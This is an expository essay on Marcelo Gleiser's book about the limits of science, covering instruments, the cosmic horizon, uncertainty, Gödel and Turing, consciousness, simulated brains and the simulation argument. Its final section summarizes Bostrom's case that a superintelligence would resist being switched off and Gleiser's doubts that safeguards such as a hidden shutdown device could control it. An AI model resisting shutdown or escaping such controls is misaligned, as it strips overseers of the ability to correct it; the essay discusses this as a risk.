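# Marcelo Gleiser's "The Island of Knowledge": the limits of science, mind and machines

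## The book and its case that measurement limits knowledge

*The Island of Knowledge: The Limits of Science and the Search for Meaning* is a popular science book by the physicist Marcelo Gleiser, published by Basic Books in June 2014. Gleiser argues that science can keep growing but can never be complete. He is a Brazilian-born theorist at Dartmouth College who works on the physics of the early universe, and he won the 2019 Templeton Prize for his writing on science, philosophy and religion as complementary routes to meaning. He once believed in a final theory, which he now says physics cannot have. In *To Unify or Not*, a 2008 essay for the website Edge, he recalled writing his doctoral thesis and dozens of papers on the unification of nature's forces, then losing faith in the idea after experiments had found no sign of unification for more than twenty years.

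The book has a prologue and 32 short chapters in three parts, according to the contents list at the bookseller NHBS. Sixteen chapters cover the cosmos, from Greek philosophy to the multiverse (the conjecture that our universe is one of many). Twelve cover matter, from ancient atomism and alchemy to quantum mechanics. Only four, under the title "Mind and Meaning", cover topics such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the prospect of thinking machines. Most of the book is therefore a history of physics and astronomy, from which the reader has to gather the argument about limits.

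The title comes from Gleiser's image of everything people know as an island in an ocean of the unknown. As the island grows, so does its shoreline, because new knowledge lets people ask questions they could not have framed before. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Marcelo Gleiser* (2015), he gave the examples of astronomy before and after the telescope, and of nonlinear dynamics before and after computers. According to a review by the cosmologist Joel Primack (2015), Gleiser traces the image in *The Island of Knowledge* to Friedrich Nietzsche and the physicists Victor Weisskopf and John Wheeler, among others.

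Gleiser's image of knowledge as an island whose shore lengthens as it grows assumes that the ocean around it is endless. On a globe, an island that spread past the equator would have a shrinking coastline and eventually none. Gleiser and the believers in a final theory disagree about whether the unknown has an end, so he needs reasons independent of the image for thinking that it has none.

Those reasons depend on a distinction between the unknown, which nobody has found out yet, and the unknowable, which nobody could find out by any method open to us. Gleiser calls the difference between "we don't know" and "we can't know" essential, in a line from the book quoted in The Nation's *Science as Salvation?*. He also uses "unknowable" more loosely, writing in a passage at the head of *The Great Unknown* (Arrowsmith, 2014) that every age has its unknowables and that the question is whether some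 of them "are here to stay". The looser usage matters because Gleiser makes both the claim that there are things science doesn't know at any given time and the much stronger claim that there are things it can never know.

### The argument from instruments

The weaker claim rests on an argument about measurement. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Science learns about the physical world only by measuring it.
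2. Every instrument has a finite range and a finite precision.
3. So at any given time there are scales of size, distance and energy that nobody has examined.
4. Something fundamental may exist at those scales.
5. A theory is final only if nothing fundamental remains to be discovered.
6. So at no time can anyone show that the theory in hand is final.

The second step of Gleiser's argument is that instruments are limited in range and precision. A telescope detects only some wavelengths, and a particle collider can reach energies only up to a certain level. Every measurement also has error bars, an estimate of how far off it may be. In a passage from the book quoted in the Farnam Street blog post *The Island of Knowledge*, Gleiser writes that "there are no perfect, zero-error measurements". If the predictions of two theories differ by less than the error bars, scientists can't tell the theories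 apart for now. Better instruments can extend the range and shrink the error bars, but they can't remove either limit.

Gleiser then says that what we call "reality" is always changing as instruments improve, which is a stronger claim than he needs. Bacteria existed before microscopes, and the microscope changed only what people had reason to believe in. The six steps still hold on this weaker reading, and a reader who thinks the world is entirely independent of our tools can accept them all.

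*Unification and the Limits of Knowledge* (2009) already contains Gleiser's argument. The essay, which won fourth prize in a Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) contest on what is ultimately possible in physics, considers the best case for unification. Suppose theorists had good general grounds for thinking that only four forces exist, and suppose that three of them (electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces) converge in strength at an energy of about 10¹⁶ GeV, where a GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of one proton's mass. Experiments at the time reached only about 10³ to 10⁴ GeV, so other forces might exist undetected anywhere in the gap.

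Gleiser spoke on the theme at the Perimeter Institute in Canada in May 2010, in a talk archived as Perimeter Institute's *What can we know of the world?* (2010). The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who was in the audience, reports on her blog, in Backreaction's *Book review* (2014), that Gleiser credits the workshop where he gave the talk with the idea for the book. She had found the talk so obvious that she wondered why anyone had invited him, and was then surprised at how many of the physicists and philosophers present wanted to dispute it.

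Gleiser introduced the phrase "empirical incompleteness" in September 2010, in *Empirical incompleteness and the search for a theory of everything*, a short piece for Physics Today. Its main example is Johannes Kepler's model of the solar system. In 1596 astronomers knew of six planets, and Kepler proposed that the spheres carrying them nest around the five Platonic solids, the only perfectly regular solids. The five solids filled the five gaps between the spheres, so the scheme explained why there were exactly six planets, and it gave their relative distances to within about 5 percent. Astronomers later found Uranus and then Neptune. Gleiser says Kepler's mistake was to give too much weight to what observers of his day happened to have seen.

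The parallel with modern physics is looser than Gleiser suggests. Kepler got his 5 percent by adjusting the order of the solids, whereas physicists have tested quantum theory and relativity to many decimal places, in settings their inventors never considered. In Scientific American's *Deep in thought*, a physics writer who heard the Perimeter talk makes the related objection that new tools bring discoveries but not usually new laws, and that existing laws account for the vast bulk of what observers find. This is a fair point about how confident physicists may be, but the sixth step still holds because it concludes only that nobody can rule out the exception.

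### Barriers that better instruments would not remove

The argument so far does not show that any particular fact is permanently out of reach, since later tools may measure what present ones cannot. Predictions that something can never be known have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte held that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about 25 years chemists were working it out from starlight.

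Gleiser's stronger claim is that nature sets some limits itself. In his own summary of the book, New Hampshire Public Radio's *No End In Sight?* (2014), he gives the shortsightedness of instruments as one reason why complete knowledge is impossible and then adds a second: the speed of light, the finite age of the universe and quantum uncertainty would restrict even a perfect instrument. (He puts the theorems of Gödel and Turing, about mathematics and computers, under the same head.)

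The cosmic horizon follows from two facts, as Gleiser explained in an earlier essay on the site of New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). No signal travels faster than light, and the universe has a finite age, about 13.8 billion years on current measurements. Light from sufficiently distant objects has not had time to arrive. One might expect the horizon to lie 13.8 billion light years away, but space has been expanding while the light was under way, so the stretches it crossed early on have since grown. If *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size now, the present distance to the horizon is

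*D* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*),

with the integral running from the Big Bang to today. Because *a* was smaller than 1 at every earlier time, *D* must exceed *c* times the age. In a universe that contained only matter the answer would be exactly three times as large, or about 41 billion light years. With the actual mixture of matter, radiation and dark energy (whatever is making the expansion speed up) it comes to about 46 billion.

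The location of the cosmic horizon depends on the observer. The textbook *Cosmology* (2000) compares it to the horizon at sea, where every ship is at the center of its own circle of visible water. The cosmic horizon is a different kind of limit from the reach of a telescope. No telescope that collects light, however large, can see into the universe's first 380,000 years or so, when it was opaque. A detector of neutrinos or gravitational waves could in principle do so, since both pass through matter that stops light. But no detector of any kind could register something beyond the cosmic horizon, because nothing has had time to reach us from there.

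The horizon moves outward as the universe ages, so some of what it hides today will come into view. But because the expansion is accelerating, light from far enough away will never reach us. Primack writes that if dark energy stays constant, every galaxy outside our own small group will have disappeared over the horizon in about 150 billion years. Other universes, if there are any, would also be beyond the horizon, so Gleiser regards the multiverse as strictly untestable, though he allows that a past collision with a neighboring universe might have left a mark on the radiation that fills space.

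The uncertainty principle sets a limit at the other end of the scale. It states that

Δ*x* · Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2,

where Δ*x* is the spread in a particle's position, Δ*p* the spread in its momentum (mass times velocity), and ħ a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Take an electron confined to within 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom. Its momentum must then be uncertain by at least 5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ kilogram-meters per second. Dividing by the electron's mass, 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, gives an uncertainty in velocity of at least 580 kilometers per second. Halving the space would double that figure. A dust grain of one microgram, pinned down just as tightly, would have a minimum uncertainty so small that it would carry the grain about 17 nanometers in a year, which is why nobody notices the principle in daily life.

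In the 2009 essay, Gleiser used an analogy to explain why this limits knowledge, and one of the book's chapter titles refers to it. An anthropologist watches an isolated tribe from behind a bush until a sentry discovers him. The tribe then behaves differently because he is there, but he still has his earlier notes. A quantum physicist has no earlier notes, because every measurement involves contact that disturbs the thing measured.

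The analogy is vivid but misleading in one respect. The tribe had a way of life before the anthropologist arrived, whereas on the standard understanding of quantum mechanics an electron does not have both a sharp position and a sharp momentum before measurement. Gleiser seems to agree, since he writes that "the act of measurement gives reality to what is being measured" (quoted in Arrowsmith). But if the electron had no such pair of values, there was nothing to know, and it is odd to call this a gap in our knowledge. Some physicists hold that particles have definite positions and motions that we cannot discover together, and on their view the uncertainty principle describes a limit on what we can know. Whether the principle marks something unknowable therefore depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and experiment has not settled that.

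The principle has a less contentious consequence that supports the argument from instruments. It allows position to be measured as finely as anyone likes, but finer measurements require more momentum and hence more energy. Resolving 10⁻²⁰ meters takes energies on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Resolving the distances that correspond to 10¹⁶ GeV would take about a trillion times more energy.

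Both barriers come from relativity and quantum mechanics, and according to the argument from instruments, nobody can show that either theory is final. Gleiser's later *How Much Can We Know?* (2018) allows for this by defining unknowables as reasonable questions that we cannot answer "unless currently accepted laws of nature are violated". The stronger claim is therefore only as secure as these two theories, which are the best-tested theories in physics.

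### Why nobody could recognize a theory of everything

A theory of everything is a hoped-for final theory that would unite all the fundamental laws of physics. In practice, this means describing gravity and the other three forces with a single theory. Gleiser grants that the name is an exaggeration, since no such theory would explain why the Earth has a single moon. He raises several objections to the project, some stronger than others.

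One of Gleiser's reasons for doubting a single unified theory is the lack of evidence. Theories that unify the forces predicted that protons decay and that single magnetic poles exist, but experimenters looked for both and found neither. In 2008 Gleiser said he would be the first to open the champagne if evidence appeared. He has also traced the appeal of a single theory to the influence of monotheism, which may explain why physicists find the idea attractive but has no bearing on whether it is true.

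Gleiser argues that even if a theory of everything succeeded, no one could verify that it was final. He told a student newspaper, in The Dartmouth's *‘Theory of Everything' cannot be found, professor says* (2010), that someone with a better instrument might always find things the theory had left out. In *Enough Already With This Theory of Everything* (2013), he wrote that even a working theory of all four forces would be "temporary and incomplete". In the 2009 essay, he also argues that any physical account of how the universe began has to assume some laws and a mathematical framework, and cannot use them to explain themselves. If the account appeals to a multiverse, one can ask where the multiverse came from.

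It follows that nobody could know a theory to be final, but not that no final theory exists. Physicists might have the right equations and be unable to prove that they were final. Gleiser sometimes conflates the two claims. In 2009 he wrote that there cannot be a final theory even in principle, and in 2015 that there are "no final theories, only better ones". Hossenfelder is more careful on Backreaction, where she writes that we can never know whether a theory is a theory of everything.

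Nobody has checked that gravity, or any other universal law, works the same way everywhere. In a passage from *The Island of Knowledge* quoted on the website The Marginalian, Gleiser accepts that scientists are justified in assuming that gravity does, given how much their theories already explain. A defender of final theories could ask to make a similar assumption. Gleiser's best reply is that this assumption would go much further beyond the evidence. Astronomers have tested gravity over a great range of distances, while the claim that nothing fundamental is left to find would have to cover some twelve orders of magnitude in energy that no accelerator has reached.

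In the book, Gleiser calls his view "neither antiscientific nor defeatist". He still regards science as our best means of reaching agreement about how nature works, but he opposes the belief that it can answer every question. He doesn't consider this defeatist, because he thinks theories have to break down for science to advance and that an end to fundamental physics would be a misfortune. Most research also does not depend on there being a final answer. He told Physics Today, for example, that whether there is life on Mars is an essential scientific question that has nothing to do with final theories. He would be content for physicists to keep looking for such theories as long as they called them "fundamental" instead of final.

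## Incompleteness, consciousness and simulated brains

The theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel and the mathematician Alan Turing fit oddly among Gleiser's limits on science, because they concern proofs and programs and would hold whatever the laws of physics were. Chapter 30 of *The Island of Knowledge* covers them, and its subtitle describes them as "disconcerting but all-important", according to a library record of the book's contents. Chapter 31 discusses consciousness and whether reality is a simulation. Gleiser also argued about minds and machines in essays for National Public Radio (NPR), written before and after the book, and in lectures for a 2017 online course.

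### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check any proof. Suppose F is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel found a way to give every sentence and proof in F a code number. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, which F can express. This let him construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in F".

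If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That would contradict G, so a consistent F cannot prove G. G asserts that F cannot prove it, so G is true. On a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, F cannot refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. A more powerful system can prove G, but as the newsletter Turing Church explains, that system will also be incomplete.

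Gödel's second theorem builds on this reasoning, which shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. F is strong enough to prove that conditional. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

VoegelinView's *The Halting Problem* recounts how Turing's 1936 result answered a question from the mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure to settle all mathematical problems of some broad class. Turing considered how to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program H could always tell, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when fed its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program will stop, and stops otherwise.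 When D is fed its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.

Turing's result implies incompleteness. If a system proved only truths and settled every question about whether a program stops, anyone could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until the answer turned up. Since nobody can solve it, any system that proves only truths must leave some of these questions open.

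This bears on science less clearly than Gleiser's list of limits implies. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. The complete laws of this world fit into a sentence or two, yet no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Physics has a similar result. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every idealized infinite material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. So undecidability restricts what people can work out from the laws of nature, but it gives no reason to think that they cannot find those laws. It therefore adds little to Gleiser's case against a final theory.

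### From incompleteness to minds

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), drew the much bolder conclusion that no machine can equal a human mathematician. If a mathematician were equivalent to a machine, some formal system F would capture everything she can prove. F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G, but she can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She can therefore do something F can't, which contradicts the assumption, and the same argument applies to any F. The Noema essay *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* makes the same inference when it credits Gödel with disproving the idea that the mind works like a formal system.

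The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent, and here F is a complete description of her own mathematical ability, presumably a very complex one. Logicians have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years on a foundation for arithmetic that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902. People cannot prove their own consistency either, as one would expect if they were machines.

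Lucas answered that anyone who claims a machine is the equal of a mind must vouch for the machine's consistency. But the mechanist needs the machine only to be consistent, which it can be even if no one can prove it. Penrose held that mathematicians know their methods are sound, at least when they take enough care. That is hard to accept as a premise, since it is very nearly the point in dispute.

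In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. This matters for Gleiser because, if Lucas and Penrose were right, mathematicians could always step outside any given system, and incompleteness would limit machines but not us. Someone who wants the theorems to show that some things are unknowable therefore has a reason to prefer Gödel's second alternative.

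Gleiser does not take the Lucas–Penrose step in his course. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, he introduces Turing as the author of the halting problem and goes straight on to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed answers whether a machine or a person is replying. He asks whether there are fundamental obstacles to a thinking machine but does not offer the halting problem as one. He says nobody knows whether a brain simulation could become conscious.

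Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses some quantum process that no computer could imitate. Chapter 27 of *The Island of Knowledge* is about the opposite idea, that consciousness might play a role in the quantum world. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as a blend of possible states, and if its basic equation is applied to the measuring device, the device ends up in a blend too. Yet people always observe a single result. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed that the observer's consciousness causes this. Most physicists see no need to involve consciousness, because contact with air and light hides any sign of a blend in a large object almost at once, long before anybody looks. Physicists still disagree about why one particular result occurs.

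### Rebuilding a brain in code

Gleiser's NPR essay *Is Freedom Just An Illusion?* (2014), published a few months before the book, discusses projects to simulate the human brain. He wrote it in response to President Obama's $100 million brain initiative and the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. As Gleiser describes their premise, if brains sustain minds, then taking a brain apart in detail and putting the information back together in a powerful computer should recreate consciousness. "Or such is the hope, anyway", he adds, and he gives no argument against it in the essay.

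He gave his reasons two years later, in WCBE's *How Does Molecular Action In The Brain Make Thoughts?* (2016). The human brain has roughly 85 billion neurons with some 15,000 connections each, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ connections in total. Gleiser imagines neuroscientists mapping all of them in a "connectome", or wiring diagram, and running it on a computer with the chemistry included. He thinks this would be well worth doing because doctors could test drugs and study injuries without human or animal subjects. Such a model might also approximate how we see and hear, but he doubts that it would explain experience.

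He relies on the Victorian physicist John Tyndall for this. In 1868 Tyndall imagined discovering that love always goes with a right-handed spiral motion of molecules in the brain and hate with a left-handed one. We would know which motion accompanies which feeling but still have no idea why. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness. Gleiser thinks some "elusive element" is missing from the physical account, but warns that declaring the problem insoluble would be dangerous. In another essay, Gleiser (2017) judged scientists as ignorant on this point as Tyndall was.

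Some philosophers, known as mysterians, think humans cannot solve the problem. The best known is Colin McGinn, who accepts that consciousness arises solely from the material world, according to Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*. McGinn thinks our minds are the wrong kind to understand how. In a 2013 essay on New Hampshire Public Radio's site, Gleiser noted that McGinn allows that a more advanced intelligence might succeed. Even if McGinn is right, people might still be able to build a conscious machine, just as farmers bred animals for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity. But the engineers who built it might have no way of knowing that it was conscious.

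Gleiser also doubts that a brain can be copied. In *Brain And Consciousness*, another of the 2017 lectures, he calls the optimism of people trying to simulate brains healthy for research but "philosophically naive". He finds it very hard to believe that anyone will collect enough information about all the neurons, connections and chemicals. This doubt extends his argument about instruments to the brain. He also finds it difficult to imagine a brain without a body producing anything close to human consciousness.

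The argument from instruments is weaker here than in physics. Because our instruments are limited, no copy of a brain will be perfect, but a mind may not need a perfect copy. Brains lose cells, change their connections every day and work amid a lot of random noise, yet people stay conscious despite this. Gleiser would have to show that a mind depends on details our instruments can't reach. His point about bodies is better, though an engineer could try to answer it by simulating the body as well.

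A reader on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, reports that Gleiser opposes the idea that conscious machines are possible. If that is right, he had softened by 2017. In the lecture he expects simulations to create "some kind of consciousness", though nothing close to ours. This is a large concession, because it means code can produce experience, and he then disagrees with the optimists only about what that experience would be like. Elsewhere in the course, he says a thinking machine has to create new instructions and new knowledge and be aware of itself. AI systems now write programs and prove new theorems, so self-awareness is the only one of these conditions that still separates them from us.

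Brain simulation has made slower progress than its promoters promised. In 2009 Markram said a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. The Blue Brain Project closed in 2024, and the Human Brain Project, a larger European program he helped launch, ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain. Researchers have done better with smaller animals. In 2024 they published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and a model based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In late 2025 a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons. Other groups have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but they had to estimate the wiring because nobody has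 mapped a whole human brain cell by cell.

The fruit fly model used very crude neurons, with almost none of the chemistry that Gleiser thought a simulation would have to include. Its success suggests that a model can leave out much of the biology and still get behavior right, but it isn't evidence about whether flies or models of them have experiences.

### Organization or life

Functionalism is the view that a thing has a mind because of what its parts do, so a machine with the right organization would have one. The physicist Sean Carroll summarized the outlook behind it in a 2015 essay for Edge, "We Are All Machines That Think". On his account, people are already machines, made of ordinary matter that obeys known laws, and such matter can think. In Preposterous Universe's *Big Picture Part Five*, Carroll compares consciousness to temperature. No single molecule has a temperature, but the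 concept is useful for describing very many molecules together. He thinks the emergence of "experiencing" should surprise us no more than that of temperature, and that the laws of physics are too well established to revise because of consciousness.

Carroll's comparison answers Gleiser's complaint that it is hard to imagine how the collective behavior of neurons could become a thought, since many true things are hard to imagine. But Tyndall would still find a gap in the comparison. Physicists can derive temperature from the motions of molecules, while nobody can yet derive what pain feels like from the firing of neurons.

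Functionalists have a more direct argument, which the computer scientist Aaronson puts to Penrose in *Can computers become conscious?* Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that send the same signals, so your behavior never changes. Does your consciousness disappear at some point? If it vanished with one particular chip, that chip would matter more than any single neuron seems to. If it faded gradually, you would insist throughout that nothing had changed. Both outcomes seem absurd, so functionalists conclude that the silicon brain is conscious.

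The argument assumes that doing the same job as a brain is enough for consciousness, but integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, denies this. It ties consciousness to the way the physical parts of a system affect one another. Koch reports in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* that the theory predicts conventional computers will experience nothing, even if they simulate human behavior, but that brain-like hardware could be conscious. According to the theory, even a complete connectome running on a conventional computer would experience nothing. The theory's originator, Giulio Tononi, was also one of the three scientists who proposed the connectome in 2005.

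In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer's software can move from one machine to another, but what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Seth thinks that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotion and the sense of self grow out of this. Even single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, need this kind of regulation. If he is right, the surgeons in the replacement argument may be attempting the impossible, since a chip that did everything a neuron does would need a metabolism.

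Seth does not claim to have proved this, and he allows that machines might become conscious as they become more like living things. He compares consciousness to the weather, since a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator does calculate. No experiment has yet settled whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Seth's view does, however, give a reason why the body should matter, which Gleiser's remark about bodies lacked.

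Gleiser's most recent work brings him closer to this position. He wrote *The Blind Spot* (2024) with the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the philosopher Evan Thompson, who had argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that mind and life share the same basic organization. According to Gleiser's website, they challenge the assumption that reality can be understood independently of human experience. In 2016 Gleiser had called consciousness an organized state of matter and hoped that scientists would find the missing ingredient. On the newer view, science starts from experience, because every observation is somebody's experience, and it is a mistake to treat experience as one more object to explain. This changes what he takes the problem to be, but it does not by itself rule out conscious machines, since someone could agree that science starts from experience and still think that a machine might have experiences.

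### Whether we are in a simulation

If simulated brains could be conscious, our own brains might be simulated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they become "posthuman" and acquire vast computing power; almost no posthuman civilizations run simulations of their ancestors; or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

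The argument is a matter of counting. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those that run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of them runs. For every real history there are then *pqN* simulated ones, so if all histories contain about as many people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

*pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

If only one civilization in a hundred gets that far, only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then *pqN* is 100 and about 99 percent of all people are simulated.

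In February 2014 Gleiser was fairly open to this idea. He compared us to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who mistake shadows on a wall for all of reality, and asked whether it would matter if we could never tell. He ended by wondering whether people might learn too much about how the mind works and lose their freedom as a result. By the time of Boise State Public Radio's *Why Reality Is Not A Video Game* (2017), he had turned against the idea. *Reality Is Not a Simulation and Why It Matters* (Gleiser, 2023) repeats most of the same objections at greater length.

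One objection is that the simulators might be simulated too, and so on without end, which raises the puzzle of a first cause. But the chain can stop at a civilization that nobody is simulating, and Bostrom's counting works just as well with several levels as with one. Gleiser also doubts that such advanced beings would care about their past, and calls a simulation of a whole universe "a colossal waste of time and energy". This doubt supports the second of Bostrom's three possibilities more than it challenges his argument. This lack of interest would also have to hold for nearly every civilization, as the example shows. In the 2023 essay, Gleiser insists that we have no insight into the motives of such beings, which undercuts his guess about their interests.

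Bostrom assumes that simulators would need to fill in only what people notice, not a whole universe in full detail. He estimates that simulating all the human minds in history would take up to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could, by his estimate, perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run the simulation in a millionth of a second.

Gleiser cares most about freedom and responsibility. He says the simulation argument assumes that we have no free will, and he fears that people who believe it will stop trying to fix the world's problems. He may be right about the danger, but a harmful belief can still be true. Bostrom also doesn't assume that the simulators control what people do. They could set up a world and let it run, and its inhabitants would make decisions by the same processes that we do now.

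Others have tried to refute the simulation hypothesis with Gödel's theorems. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Physicists just debunked the idea that we’re living in a simulation*, Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues argue that no algorithm could give a complete account of reality, and hence that nobody could simulate it. The Game of Life gives reason to doubt this argument, because a laptop can run it even though no algorithm can answer every question about it. To simulate a world, a computer has to produce the next moment from the present one, which doesn't require it to prove every truth about that world.

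Gleiser's 2017 and 2023 essays both leave out a better objection, which targets Bostrom's explicit assumption that a suitable computer program would be conscious. Anyone who rejects this assumption can reply that we are conscious and therefore are not programs. Gleiser's doubts about copying brains are not enough to support this reply, since posthumans might have far better instruments than ours and could simulate bodies along with brains. But if Seth is right that consciousness requires life, the people in Bostrom's simulations would experience nothing, and we could be sure that we are not among them.

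## What the limits imply for superintelligence

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014, a month after *The Island of Knowledge*. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom argues that people may well build one and would probably get only one chance to give it the right goals. In his view, a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could make no more once it was off.

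In his articles on superintelligence, Gleiser treats the danger as real and asks what people should do about it. He doesn't say that no machine can escape the limits on knowledge, though one might expect him to.

### Gleiser's response to Bostrom

Gleiser first discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an October 2014 NPR article with the same main title, carried by WUNC. He had only recently started reading the book, and he retells two comparisons from its opening pages. The first is that gorillas now depend on human goodwill to survive, and people might one day depend on machines in the same way. The second is a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl to look after them and protect them from the cat. A few object that nobody knows how to tame an owl, but a search party sets out anyway to find an egg. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished, and Gleiser says that our own story has no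 ending yet either. "The crucial question", he writes, "is how we will decide to end it."

This assumes that people will get to decide, which the gorilla comparison puts in doubt. Gleiser (2015) dropped the assumption seven months later in an essay on the film *Ex Machina*. He called an AI more creative and powerful than people the "greatest threat to our species", and said that machines more intelligent than us would be the ones to decide whether we could live together. He thought such AI was still far off, though he noted predictions that it would arrive within decades.

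Gleiser also became more pessimistic about safeguards. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Do Great Harm or Great Good?* (Gleiser, 2015), he proposed writing moral values into an AI's code, adding a shutdown device that the AI would not know about and could not reach over a network, and agreeing on global treaties. A few years later, in Orbiter's *It Became Like a God*, he wrote that people who expect safeguards to control a far superior mind "may be as deluded as Viktor Frankenstein was".

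Gleiser worried much less about the AI of the time. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, Gleiser (2016) replied that the jump from a game with fixed rules to human-like intelligence in a messy world was still huge, and that people could "sleep in peace for the foreseeable future". In Orbiter's *Fear of the Future*, written around 2018, he expected job losses long before any machine takeover. He still called it reckless to press on with AI research simply "because we can".

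In the October 2014 article, Gleiser promised to review *Superintelligence* in more detail. His website lists three later posts that touch on Bostrom's ideas, but none is a fuller review, and the site describes the October article itself as the review. Gleiser seems to have said little about AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a caption on his site, he says his Twitter post about ChatGPT went viral and hopes that people's fascination will lead to more ethical care in how AI is trained.

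### Extending the brain instead

Gleiser has also questioned whether a superintelligence would be a separate machine. In *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, an essay for Edge, Gleiser (2015) argues that people are "already transhuman" because they have pacemakers and titanium joints and feel lost without their phones. He suggests that the future of intelligence may lie inside the human brain, with digital technology extending its powers.

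The essay is much more cheerful than the book's chapter 31, "Sinister Dreams of Transhuman Machines", but Gleiser had probably not changed his mind in between. In June 2014, the month the book appeared, he had already written in an essay on New Hampshire Public Radio's site that "we are becoming a new species", and his main worry was inequality. He seems to welcome machines that extend people and to fear machines that replace them. Even so, Gleiser (2017) found the science behind the grander promises of transhumanism "decidedly elusive".

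Bostrom had considered this route in *Superintelligence* and doubted that brain implants would achieve much soon. Surgery is risky, and a healthy person can already get information from a computer by looking at a screen. The eye sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, so the main limit is how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives. An implant that only delivered more data would not speed that up.

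Extending the brain would not avoid superintelligence either. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, covers biological beings as well as machines, so a sufficiently enhanced person would count. Gleiser asked in the 2015 interview whether a "super-smart post-human creature" would share our morals, and Bostrom asks much the same question about machines.

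### Limits that would also apply to a machine

Hossenfelder's review on Backreaction lists the limits in Gleiser's book as the speed of light, quantum uncertainty, Gödel's theorems and the finite capacity of the human brain. Only the last is specific to humans. The speed of light and quantum uncertainty constrain anything that observes the world, and Gödel's theorems constrain any formal system, whoever or whatever uses it.

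A machine on Earth could not know everything, because it would have the same cosmic horizon as the people who built it, and quantum uncertainty would affect its measurements as much as theirs. But to surpass people it would only have to know more than they do, and designing a drug or breaking into a computer would not require knowledge of anything beyond the cosmic horizon.

Physics also limits how fast a machine can compute, but the limit is very high. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* to perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter, with an energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If each of the brain's 1.3 × 10¹⁵ connections carries a signal about once a second, a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Engineers will never get near Lloyd's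 figure, but a machine 10³⁰ times slower would still perform several hundred thousand times as many operations per second as a brain.

Gleiser's point that no measurement is perfect has more practical force. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly exponentially, at some rate λ. A forecast therefore stays within a tolerable error Δ only until the time

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

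The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so much better measurements extend it only a little. If errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise add about 20 days. The gain would be smaller for weather, where the smallest errors grow fastest. Even a superintelligence could not predict a particular thunderstorm a year ahead. But it might not need long forecasts, since it could watch events and adjust its plans.

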